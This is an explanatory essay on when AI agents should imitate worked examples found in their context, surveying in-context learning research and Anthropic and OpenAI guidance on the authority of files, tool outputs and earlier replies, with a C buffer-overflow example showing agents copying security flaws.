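# When an AI Agent Should Copy a Worked Example It Finds in Its Working Context

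## What counts as a worked example, and where an agent meets one

AI agents are programs, built around a language model, that carry out tasks such as writing software or preparing reports. They read files, run commands and act on the results. They often come across finished work that resembles what the user has asked for, such as a similar function, last quarter's version of a report or a sample in a manual. Language models tend to imitate such material. This is often what the user wants, but it sometimes spreads a mistake. Two invented cases show the difficulty.

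A public library's phone app exchanges data with its lending software through endpoints, which are addresses on a server where another program can send a request and get data back. A request to `/loans/5512` returns the details of loan 5512 as labelled values called fields: `loanId`, `memberId`, `dueDate`. A developer asks an agent to add an endpoint for reservations. The agent opens the files for loans and members, sees that every field name joins two words and capitalizes the second, and names its own fields `reservationId` and `pickupDate`. Copying the style was right because `reservation_id` and `pickup_date` would have worked just as well but given whoever maintains the phone app two styles to remember.

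The second agent works on a program in C, a programming language that leaves it to the programmer to make sure data fits the memory reserved for it. The program receives messages over a network, each consisting of some text and a number that gives the text's length. An existing function, `read_title`, copies a book's title into a space of 64 bytes, enough for about 64 letters. The developer asks the agent to complete `read_author`, which should do the same for the author's name, with the same amount of space. The agent models the new function on the old one:

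```c
int read_title(struct record *r, const struct message *m) {
    memcpy(r->title, m->text, m->length);
    return 0;
}

int read_author(struct record *r, const struct message *m) {
    memcpy(r->author, m->text, m->length);
    return 0;
}
```

The command `memcpy` copies as many bytes as its last argument specifies, whether or not there is room for them. Both functions lack a length check, which would reject a message whose text is too long for the available space, so the program now has two security holes instead of one. The line `if (m->length > sizeof r->author) return -1;` would be enough here. Without it, a 500-byte message overwrites the next 436 bytes in memory, and an attacker may be able to use such messages to crash the program or take control of it.

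Both agents found the nearest finished piece of work of the right kind and wrote a new one to match. The second agent was not wrong to consult `read_title`, which gave it the order of the arguments and the use of 0 to signal success. The rest of the program may well depend on both. Asking whether an agent should copy an example is therefore too coarse. A designer wants selective copying, in which the agent adopts what is sound and relevant in an example and leaves out what is faulty or does not fit, though it is hard to tell these parts apart.

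### Agents, context and in-context learning

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own it can only produce more text. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The model receives the task and a list of tools, then writes a request to use one, for example to open a file. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then continues the longer text, perhaps with another request, and the loop repeats until the model judges the task finished.

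The context is all the text the model can draw on at a given moment. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its programming agent, this includes every message in the conversation, every file the agent reads and the output of every command. The context also includes the standing instructions that the harness loads at the start. An agent therefore assembles much of its own context as it works. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how programming agents explore a project and load files from it, which lets them match its style and find code to reuse. The second agent loaded `read_title` into its context this way, though nobody had mentioned it.

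While an agent works, the model's weights (the billions of numbers set in training) stay fixed, but its behaviour still changes with the examples in its context. This change is called in-context learning. The term came into wide use with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. There, a person puts a few demonstrations into the prompt, the text that the model receives at the start. Each demonstration is an input with its answer, such as an English sentence and its French translation. The prompt ends with a new English sentence, which the model translates. GPT-3's context was small by present standards and typically had room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that "learning" is a loose word here, since they leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one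 from its training.

Developers used to retrain the model for each task. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, an account of building the agent Manus, Ji (2025) recalls that this often took weeks per attempt in the days of BERT, an early language model. A demonstration takes minutes to write. It can also show things that are tedious to describe. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", which doesn't specify the columns or the layout. One finished table would make most of those details clear.

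In education, a worked example is a problem shown with its solution for a pupil to study. For agents, the term has to cover any finished work in the context that could serve as a pattern for the current task, even if it is poor or nobody meant it as a pattern. A demonstration is a worked example that somebody put in the prompt on purpose. Whether a text counts also depends on the task, so `read_title` is a worked example for an agent that has to write `read_author`, but not for one correcting the spelling in the manual. A written rule such as "capitalise the second word of a field name" is not a worked example, although rules often come with examples, which do not always match them.

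### Where the examples come from

Demonstrations are the most obvious source of worked examples. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says examples are among the most reliable ways to steer a model's "output format, tone, and structure". It advises developers to separate them from the instructions with tags, and to vary them so that the model does not "pick up unintended patterns". Variety matters because the model can also imitate features the developer did not mean it to copy. If all three sample replies to customers open with an apology, the model may well apologise to a customer who wrote to say thank you.

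Users supply templates, which vary widely in how strictly the agent must follow them. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices*, a guide to writing instruction packages that an agent loads when a task calls for them, includes both a strict template and a flexible one. The strict one is a report outline with the instruction "ALWAYS use this exact template structure". The flexible one has much the same headings but is presented as "a sensible default format" that the agent should adapt using its judgment. Both outlines mark in square brackets what the agent has to fill in. If a user hands over an old report and says "do it like this one", there are no brackets, and the agent has to work out for itself that it should keep the headings but not the sales figures.

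In programming, most examples are code in the same project. Sometimes the user points to one. A sample request in Anthropic's *Claude Code*, an earlier guide to the same agent, asks for a new calendar widget (a small component on a web page), names the file `HotDogWidget.php` as a good example to start with, and tells the agent to follow the pattern. More often the agent finds the code by searching, as in both opening cases. Existing work that shows how a project made an earlier choice is a precedent. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, define precedents in a code repository as "past implementation decisions that may guide subsequent changes". A court usually gives reasons with its decision, but code, as Zhu and colleagues point out, records what an earlier developer chose and rarely why. If a developer wrote a long chain of if-then tests where a lookup table would do,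 the reason may have been an old requirement or only personal taste.

Documentation and web pages are full of snippets. Each is generally written to show one thing clearly, so it leaves out error handling and other distracting details. Snippets also go out of date while remaining readable. Few pages on the open web separate outdated methods from current ones as clearly as Anthropic's guide to writing skills recommends, which is to move them into an "old patterns" section with the date they lapsed.

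Tool descriptions are an easily overlooked source of worked examples. The harness gives the model a short text about each tool and its inputs, and these texts often contain sample values. In Anthropic's *Define tools*, the description of a weather tool's location input reads "The city and state, e.g. San Francisco, CA". Developers can also add complete sample inputs, which for the weather tool give more information than the description. One uses "Tokyo, Japan", which shows that a country can replace the state. Another gives New York with no unit of temperature, which shows that the unit is optional. The model has to learn these rules from the samples without using San Francisco when the task concerns another city.

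Agents also find worked examples in their own earlier work. Many keep notes in a file outside the context, which they or a later session can read back in. Some systems store memory records, which are whole accounts of earlier tasks and how the agent did them, and retrieve them as examples when a similar task comes up. What the agent has already written in the current session can serve as an example too. An agent that has summarised thirty files has thirty worked examples in its context when it starts on the thirty-first. If the first summary was two paragraphs long for no particular reason, the rest are likely to be the same length.

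Which of these examples are in the context depends partly on chance. When the context fills up, Claude Code has the model summarize the conversation. The agent then continues with that summary and, according to Anthropic, the five files it opened most recently. A good example it read an hour ago may be reduced to a sentence of description, while a poor one is kept in full because the agent happened to open it more recently.

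### Format, convention, method and content

What an agent can take from an example falls under four heads.

Format means which parts a piece of work has, their order, and how they look on the page. Developers save each change to a program with a short description called a commit message, and Anthropic's guide to writing skills gives three sample messages. One begins "fix(reports): correct date formatting in timezone conversion". The guide then states the pattern as a rule, with the type of change first, then the part of the program in brackets, a brief description, and the details. The third sample has no brackets because it describes a general clean-up, not a change to one part. An agent given only the rule would probably have invented something to put in the brackets.

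A convention is a choice among equally correct ways of doing something. In typical examples from Zhu and colleagues, a field can be named `project_id` or `projectId`, and an identifier can be sent as the number 1 or the text "1". Either choice passes the same tests. Some formats are also conventions, such as a project's layout for commit messages, which its developers could have chosen differently. But a format is not a convention when only one will work, as when another program reads a report and rejects it if a heading is missing.

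Method is how the work gets its result: the steps, their order, the checks, and the formula or code library used. In `read_title` the method is to copy the text and report success. Copying a method also copies its omissions, which makes method the riskiest of the four to copy. A missing line is harder to notice than a wrong one because there is nothing to read, and the new function looks complete when it has everything the old one has.

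Content is the particulars, such as names, figures, dates and places like San Francisco. Most of these belong to the old task and should not be copied, but some need to be copied exactly. For example, the same guide to writing skills has a sample instruction for changing the structure of a database, with a one-line command and the words "Run exactly this script". An agent that treated that command as a loose illustration and dropped the option that makes a backup would be making a serious mistake.

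A single example can be a good guide under one head and a bad one under another:

| Example and new task | Format | Convention | Method | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans endpoint, for a reservations endpoint | Good: a reply made up of labelled fields | Good: names in the style of `dueDate` | Doubtful: depends on who may look up what | Bad: the fields of a loan |
| `read_title`, for `read_author` | Good: a short function with one job | Good: order of arguments, 0 for success | Bad: no length check | Bad: the destination, `title` |
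| Last quarter's sales report, for this quarter's | Good: headings and their order | Good: amounts in thousands | Doubtful: the firm may now count sales differently | Bad: the figures |
| "Tokyo, Japan", for a weather request about Lyon | Good: city, comma, country | Good: the English name of the country | None shown | Bad: the city |

The doubtful entry in the first row slightly complicates the good outcome of the first case. Suppose only librarians use the loans endpoint, so its code lets anyone who has logged in look up any loan. Members will use the reservations endpoint from their phones. If the agent copies the method along with the field names, every member can read every other member's reservations. The method is correct for the loans endpoint because only librarians use it.

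### The decisions an agent faces

An agent with a worked example in its context has several decisions to make, and the early ones narrow the later ones. It first determines whether anyone entitled to direct the task wants it to follow the example, and in which respects. For instance, the user who insists on an exact template has settled the headings, but nobody has said what they want for `read_title`.

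Then the agent has to decide how carefully to check the example. A field name needs only a glance, but code that handles messages from strangers needs much more checking. Where several conventions would work, the agent has to choose one, which is easy when the neighbouring files all use the same style and harder when they are split evenly between two. It has to look for faults that would make the example wrong even in its original place, and decide what to tell the user about any it finds. It also has to check that the example fits the new task, because an example without faults can still be wrong there, as the loans endpoint was. Finally, if the example is a record of an earlier run, the agent has to ask all the same questions and also whether the run really succeeded or was only recorded as a success.

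## Why language models copy the examples they are shown

Language models copy because of how developers train them. During training, the model reads text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Most text repeats itself. A surname that appears once in a news story will probably appear again, and the tenth line of a price list has the same layout as the first nine. Faults repeat too. A programmer who left the length check out of one function will quite likely leave it out of the next, so a model predicts the text better by repeating the omission than by adding the check.

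After this stage, developers train models to follow instructions and finish tasks. This later training can reward correct work, but it starts from a model that already continues whatever pattern it finds in its context.

### Copying what came next last time

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced the simplest form of copying to a kind of head called an induction head, which depends on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

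1. At "sat", the head in the earlier layer adds a record that the preceding token was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head compares the current token with all such records and finds the match at "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" forward, which makes it more probable as the next token.

Once the model has written "sat", the same steps produce "on" and then the rest of the sentence. The procedure works even on random tokens the model has never seen together, because it relies on repetition rather than meaning. The procedure also copies omissions. In the C program described earlier, `read_title` goes straight from its opening brace to `memcpy`. After the opening brace of `read_author`, an induction head would raise the probability of `memcpy` again, although the length check belongs there.

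Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Induction heads formed at the same time as the models suddenly became better at using early parts of a text to predict later ones. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of this ability, but for large models the evidence was only a correlation. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a causal test on somewhat larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

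Literal copying can't be the whole explanation, because a prompt with ten English words and their French translations does not contain the translation of the eleventh. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads. Function vector heads carry a compact representation of the demonstrated task, such as "translate into French", to the place where the model answers. Yin and Steinhardt disabled each kind in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and gave the models ten demonstrations of each task. Accuracy fell sharply without the function vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, disabling the induction heads did about as much harm as disabling random heads, as long as the strongest function vector heads stayed active. Earlier work had credited induction heads with more, partly because Olsson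 and colleagues measured how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th, rather than accuracy on demonstrated tasks. The two kinds of head are still related, since many function vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later.

### Inferring which task produced the examples

In-context learning can also be described without reference to heads. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and form. A short biography, for instance, typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to work out from the first sentences what sort of document it is dealing with. The same ability lets it use demonstrations. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian"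 and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish", as if it had inferred that the task is to state nationalities. With a finite list of possible tasks, the account comes down to one formula:

*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(answer | task, prompt) × *p*(task | prompt)

The sum runs over the tasks, and each new demonstration changes the last term. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the correct task comes to dominate as demonstrations accumulate. They tested the theory on small models and an artificial dataset, so the theory is best read as an approximate description of what models do.

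Examples can quickly change the answer, as an invented case shows. A prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and there are only two possible tasks. In the normal task, praise is labelled "positive". In the flipped task, someone has deliberately swapped the labels, so praise is labelled "negative". Before any examples, the flipped task has a probability of 2%. Under either task, 10% of the labels are mistakes. If the first review is full of praise, the label "negative" has a probability of 90% under the flipped task and 10% under the normal one, so seeing that label multiplies the odds of the flipped task by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds start at 2 to 98, and after *n* flipped examples they are (2/98) × 9ⁿ.

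| Flipped examples | Odds of the flipped task | Probability of the flipped task | Probability that the next label is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 62% | 60% |
| 3 | 14.9 | 94% | 85% |

The last column allows for slips, so it can never exceed 90%. A correctly labelled example divides the odds of the flipped task by 9, which cancels the effect of a flipped example. The results depend heavily on the assumed rate of slips, and a reader who expects many slips has good reason to be slow to follow the examples. If 30% of labels were slips, each flipped example would multiply the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and three of them would raise the probability of the flipped task to only 21%.

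### What happens when the examples are wrong

The best-known test of these ideas on real models, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), seemed to show that labels hardly matter. Min and colleagues tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models generally still did better than with no demonstrations. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences did more harm, lowering performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels are possible, what the inputs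 are like and what format to use. The models had already learned in training which label suits which input.

A year later, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) deliberately flipped the labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They used 16 demonstrations per class and increased the share of flipped labels from none to all. They still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped labels would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would have scored about 10%. Small models changed much less, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance. Larger models followed the flipped examples more, although they presumably also had stronger expectations from training to overcome. Instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) weakened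 the effect. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% with all labels flipped, but its instruction-tuned version never fell clearly below chance.

Both results can be true, because random labels and flipped labels are different evidence. Wei and colleagues point out that choosing randomly between two labels leaves about half of the examples correct. In the arithmetic above, eight flipped and eight correct examples cancel, so the flipped task stays at 2%, whereas sixteen flipped examples all favor the flipped task. The studies also differed in the models they tested. The largest model Min and colleagues tested was the original GPT-3, which did not follow flipped labels in the later study either. Even in Min and colleagues' data, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

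The arithmetic exaggerates the effect of each label. Sixteen random labels will often include nine wrong and seven right, and that surplus of two would raise the probability of the flipped task to 62%. Real models were much steadier, so they seem to treat a single label as weaker evidence than a 10% error rate implies.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) examined where inside a model wrong examples reduce accuracy. They gave 11 models up to 40 demonstrations, either with correct labels or with labels exchanged by a fixed rule, so that every sport might be labelled "animal". They then read off the answer the model would have given if processing had stopped after each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was as high with false demonstrations as with true ones. After what the researchers call a critical layer, which fell between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on nearly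 every dataset, accuracy rose with true demonstrations and fell with false ones. Removing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy on false demonstrations from 37% to 48%, and lowered its accuracy on true ones by less than two points.

The errors on false demonstrations came mainly from attention heads in the later layers that find similar earlier examples and copy their labels. Removing five such heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap between true and false demonstrations by an average of 38.9% over 14 datasets, with almost no loss on true ones. This kind of removal helped less in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, where removing the late layers raised accuracy on false demonstrations by only about one point.

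Halawi and colleagues also compared random and exchanged labels in the same model, GPT-J. With 40 demonstrations, it lost 28 points when the labels were consistently exchanged and 15 when they were random. This supports the idea that models follow wrong examples more when the errors are consistent, though 15 points is still a sizeable loss. The number of examples also matters, including for longer examples that spell out their reasoning. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that wrong reasoning or wrong final answers in four or five such examples made little difference, but 40 of them cut accuracy by nearly half. An agent that reads dozens of similar files may well be closer to the 40-example case.

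### Which examples identify a task

More recently, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) examines what an example must contain for a model to tell which task it illustrates. It describes a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. The task could be to name the capital or the largest city. Both examples fit both tasks, so in the earlier arithmetic each multiplies the odds by 1, and a hundred more like them would not help. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul shows that the task is to name the largest city, because neither city is a capital.

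To test this, Tong and colleagues asked models to match countries with sports. Some demonstrations used a distinctive national sport, which made the rule clear, while others used sports that could be linked to the country in several ways. With eight demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, scored 60% with the clear set and 20% with the ambiguous one. In another experiment, the same model saw additions written with the wrong sign. When every demonstration used × for addition, the model's confidence in the correct digits settled as examples accumulated. When the sign varied between demonstrations, its confidence still fluctuated with close to 50 examples. Models can thus learn a strange notation from examples that use it consistently.

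Ambiguous examples are common in real projects. A file whose fields are `id`, `title` and `author` does not show whether the project writes `dueDate` or `due_date`. Three functions without a length check fit equally well with a programmer who forgot it and with a program that checks every message before passing it to them. The agent can't learn which is true by reading more functions of the same kind, but it might by reading the code that calls them.

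Examples can also be too uniform. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters to classify short descriptions of cats and dogs. When all eight examples were labelled "cat" and the models then had to classify a dog, none got more than 12% right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 86% to 0%, but got 42% when one of the eight labels was "dog". A single correct "dog" example just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect. Liu warns that systems that automatically retrieve similar examples may produce such one-sided prompts by accident. A support agent that looks up eight past complaints, all of which ended in a refund, is in a similar position.

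Liu regards these results as evidence against the task-inference account. The all-cat prompt is weak evidence for this, since eight identical labels strongly suggest that the task is to answer "cat" every time. The results from prompts labelled with a mixture of five nonsense words are better evidence. No sensible task produces such labels, so a model that infers tasks should fall back on ordinary words. Instead, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". A defender of the account could reply that "answer with one of these five words" is itself a task, if an odd one. This reply works, but it makes the account harder to refute, because almost any behaviour fits some task.

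### When examples override what training taught

Examples that contradict a moderate-sized model's training often disrupt its answers without teaching it a new rule. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight demonstrations. With correct labels, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B classified 92.5% of film-review sentences correctly. With the labels swapped, the figure fell to 47.4%, close to guessing. A model that ignored the examples would have stayed near 90%, and one that adopted the swapped labels would have dropped to around 10%.

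Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, explain how the balance changes with size. They began with two invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. As the model processes each label, attention heads in the middle layers attach the class of the preceding sentence to it. When the model reads a new sentence, heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, match its class with the stored classes and copy the corresponding label. A reader is in effect an induction head that matches a kind of sentence instead of a particular word. This connects literal copying with the more abstract process of doing the demonstrated task.

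If the labels are ordinary words, their meanings compete with the readers. Gao and Gao ran each prompt with the natural labels and again with the labels exchanged, to separate the influence of the demonstrations from that of the words. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the two influences were about equal, and exchanged labels left the model undecided. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the demonstrations had more influence, and the model typically gave the exchanged label nearly three times the probability of the natural one. The readers were stronger in this model, and so was a group of heads, which the researchers call brakes, that suppress the meaning of the label words. Instruction tuning of the 4-billion-parameter model made both influences about two and a half times as strong and left their ratio nearly unchanged. The rise that Wei and colleagues saw across large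 models of 2022 therefore also appears in much smaller, newer ones, and Gao and Gao offer a mechanism for it.

A model should not resist examples merely because they contradict its training, since such examples can correct its errors. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. These models often say that a peacock has two legs, as real peacocks do, even when the picture has been edited to show three. The researchers added other pictures with correct answers to the prompt, such as a dog with five legs, and did the same for questions about colours, shapes, directions and positions. Sixteen demonstrations raised the accuracy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by 27.2 points on the misleading pictures and changed it by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The demonstrations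 varied their answers and, where possible, mixed edited with ordinary pictures, so for counting questions the model had to count rather than copy the most frequent answer.

However, the same model became 6.3 points less accurate at counting the legs of ordinary animals, a small overcorrection. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the misleading pictures. Examples also didn't supply a missing ability. When Wang and colleagues asked for the number of simple shapes in a picture, from 8 to 16, demonstrations improved accuracy for some numbers and reduced it for others. In an agent, this kind of overriding is useful whenever a project's rules differ from common practice, for example if it stores prices in cents where most programs use whole currency units. Training models only to rely less on examples would reduce this useful overriding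 as well as the harmful copying.

### Old models, small models and agents that reason first

Much of this evidence comes from models far weaker than those in current agents. The causal evidence for induction heads is from small models, and none of the models whose internals Halawi and colleagues examined is newer than Llama 2, from 2023. Min and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues, used models from 2022 or earlier, some of them very large. The studies by Liu, Krishna Kumar, and Gao and Gao use recent models, but none above 12 billion parameters. Gao and Gao say that their account does not cover instruction following or long tasks. The experiments on 235-billion-parameter models by Tong and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are probably the best guide to current systems, at least for the behaviour they measured.

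A larger difference is that most of these tests scored a short answer the model gave immediately. A current agent usually writes out some reasoning first, and may open more files or run a test before it answers, which can weaken the influence of examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that recent strong models tend to ignore the content of worked solutions to mathematical problems and take little except the output format. Mathematics may be a special case, however, because the model can solve the problem without an example, but it can't work out a project's naming style or message format without one.

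Reasoning does not stop models from copying either. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that carried over steps, and even the conclusion, from an example that only resembled the new problem, and Sun and colleagues found programming agents reproducing vulnerabilities from the code around them. A model predicts its reasoning from its context, which includes the example. The reasoning then becomes part of that context, so writing "`read_title` never checks the length" makes the model more likely to include a check in `read_author`, while writing "follow the pattern in `read_title`" makes it more likely to repeat the fault.

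## Deciding what authority an example has

An example in the context influences a model whether or not anyone wanted the model to copy it, so the agent has to work out separately what the example is evidence of. It may be evidence that someone wants the work done a certain way, or that a certain way works. An example can support one of these claims without supporting the other, but people confuse the two when they say "that's how we do it here".

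A template that a user attaches to a request is strong evidence of what the user wants, but it may not be evidence that the result will work, since the user may have only just downloaded it. A snippet from a payment company's official manual very probably works, but its presence there doesn't show whether this user wants to take payments through that company. The library's loans endpoint is some evidence both of what the user wants and of what works. If it has run for years without complaint, it presumably works for librarians, and somebody chose its field names, though perhaps not the person now giving the agent its task.

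A developer's authority settles what is wanted, but not whether the code works. A developer can decide that all field names should look like `dueDate`, and the agent should comply even if it would have chosen another style. If the developer had pointed to `read_title` and told the agent to do it the same way, the agent would have known to keep the order of the arguments. It would still have had little reason to think the function safe, because the developer's approval can't make a 500-byte message fit into 64 bytes.

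### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish long documents on how their models should behave, and train their models on the principles in them. The passages on context material cover instructions found in documents, files and web pages. They do not address worked examples directly, so readers have to infer how the guidance applies to examples.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and users. Documents, search results and tool results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply carry them out, but should take their presence into account when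 it works out what its principals want. The same applies to the output of subagents, which are copies of the model that do part of a task and return the result. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of low-quality websites.

If an explicit "use this format" in a stray file does not bind Claude, then a file that merely uses the format doesn't either. The file is still information, though, and Askell and colleagues give a reason to take it seriously. They ask Claude to attend to "background desiderata", the standards a user expects a response to meet but doesn't state, and might not think of even if asked. Their example is a user who probably doesn't want Claude to switch programming languages. The request doesn't mention the language, so an agent usually learns it from the existing code.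 A project's naming style seems to be the same sort of standard, so the agent in the library case was right to follow it without an instruction.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a stricter ranking. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, then defaults that the context can override. Quoted text, file attachments, tool outputs and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default, but someone higher in the ranking can delegate authority to them, and a user can do so implicitly. When a user asks a coding assistant to build a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to act on relevant code comments, the project's README (an introduction for newcomers) and its AGENTS file (standing guidance for agents). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe implicit authority as a clarification made in October 2025, and list no further change on this point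 in the two revisions since, in December 2025 and August 2026.

Delegation can also be partial. In one of OpenAI's cases, a developer tells a shop's customer service model to adapt its style to a quoted note of a customer's preferences, but to ignore anything in the note that would affect the substance of its replies. The listed preferences are a thank-you at the end of every reply and whatever shipping discount the customer requests. The model should refuse free shipping and end its reply with the thank-you. OpenAI counts leaving out the thank-you as a violation too. An agent told to "use last quarter's report for the layout" can likewise treat the report's headings as binding but not its figures.

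It is often unclear whether anyone has delegated authority. OpenAI asks the model to ignore instructions in tool outputs that are clearly unrelated to the task, and to follow those that the user clearly intends and that carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should act on its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption and uncertainty in the final answer". Almost the same rules apply to examples, and agents need them constantly. As OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains, users give agents underspecified instructions and expect them to fill in the details, and a project's existing work is often the best place to find those details.

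### How standing varies with the source

| Where the example comes from | Evidence that someone wants it copied | Evidence that it works | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user or developer, as the pattern to follow | Strong, in the respects they named | Weak, unless they have used it before | Follow it and report problems |
| The project's instruction file | Strong, unless it is out of date | Moderate | Follow it unless the user asks for something else |
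| Existing project code | Moderate for conventions, weak for methods | Moderate, for the job it does now | Follow its conventions and check its methods |
| A tool result, such as a sample reply from a server | Weak | Strong for that tool's own format | Match the format where the tool requires it |
| A web page | Almost none | Depends on who published it | Use it for reference |
| The agent's own earlier output | None, until the user approves it | Weak, until something tests it | Compare it with the original request |

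These defaults are inferences from the two companies' documents, and the boundaries between rows are loose. An agent receives nearly everything it reads as a tool result, including project files and web pages, so how a text arrived is a poor guide to its authority. OpenAI asks the model to consider how much the user probably knows about the text and controls it. An AGENTS.md file in the current project is probably more trustworthy than a `stuff.txt` in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves no trust. The same test works for examples. Someone on the team probably read the loans endpoint before it went into use, whereas a script in the downloads folder may have come from anywhere. Someone hostile may even have planted an example, which is another reason to give little weight to material of unknown origin.

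An agent can easily give its own earlier output too much authority because there can be so much of it. Thirty summaries of the same length look like a house style even if the length of the first was an accident. But if the user read the first five and told the agent to carry on, the user has approved that length and the agent should keep to it.

### How well models keep to this ranking

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not fully behave as these documents describe. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested what models do when an instruction conflicts with an example. A user gave the model a simple instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, but the conversation also contained earlier replies that the researchers had written in the model's name and that followed a different pattern. Under OpenAI's ranking, the model should always follow the instruction,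 because its own messages have no authority. Across 16 instructions and conversations of up to 50 turns, the 13 models' average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%. Standard measures of capability poorly predicted which models would follow it, so a designer has to test the particular model in use.

The models that followed earlier replies in their context had some reason to do so. Developers can insert replies that the model never wrote, and some do this to supply demonstrations. An earlier reply may therefore be a pattern the developer wants repeated or just a record of what the model happened to do, and the two look identical. A model that always ignored earlier replies would fail to follow these demonstrations.

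A single example can change how a model interprets a rule. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes tests in which a rule gave a word a new meaning and one later sentence used the word. The models interpreted the rule differently depending on how that sentence related to it.

Order also matters. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) compares conflicting instructions from different sources in 50 scenarios that involve tools or writing files. Each instruction appeared once on its own and once inside realistic text, such as a 200-word operator prompt or a project file that a tool returned. In the realistic version, models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models followed an operator's instruction that came first 76% to 85% of the time when it appeared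 on its own, but only 46% to 70% of the time inside realistic text. Realistic text could also help an operator's instruction that was weak on its own. The paper tested instructions rather than worked examples, but an agent reads most of its examples after its instructions, so the same bias would favour the examples. Until developers can train models to rank sources more dependably, it seems sensible to repeat an important rule near where the agent will need it.

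### Writing examples that models will read as intended

People who write prompts have more control over how much authority an example has than the models do. Anthropic advises developers to put examples in tags, make them closely mirror the real use, and vary them enough to cover unusual cases. The advice on relevance and variety makes sense only if models read examples rather literally and treat whatever the examples have in common as part of the request. Anthropic also warns that the formatting of the prompt itself can influence the answer, so text that nobody meant as an example can act as one. For instance, removing markdown (the symbols that produce headings and bold type) from a prompt can reduce the markdown in the reply.

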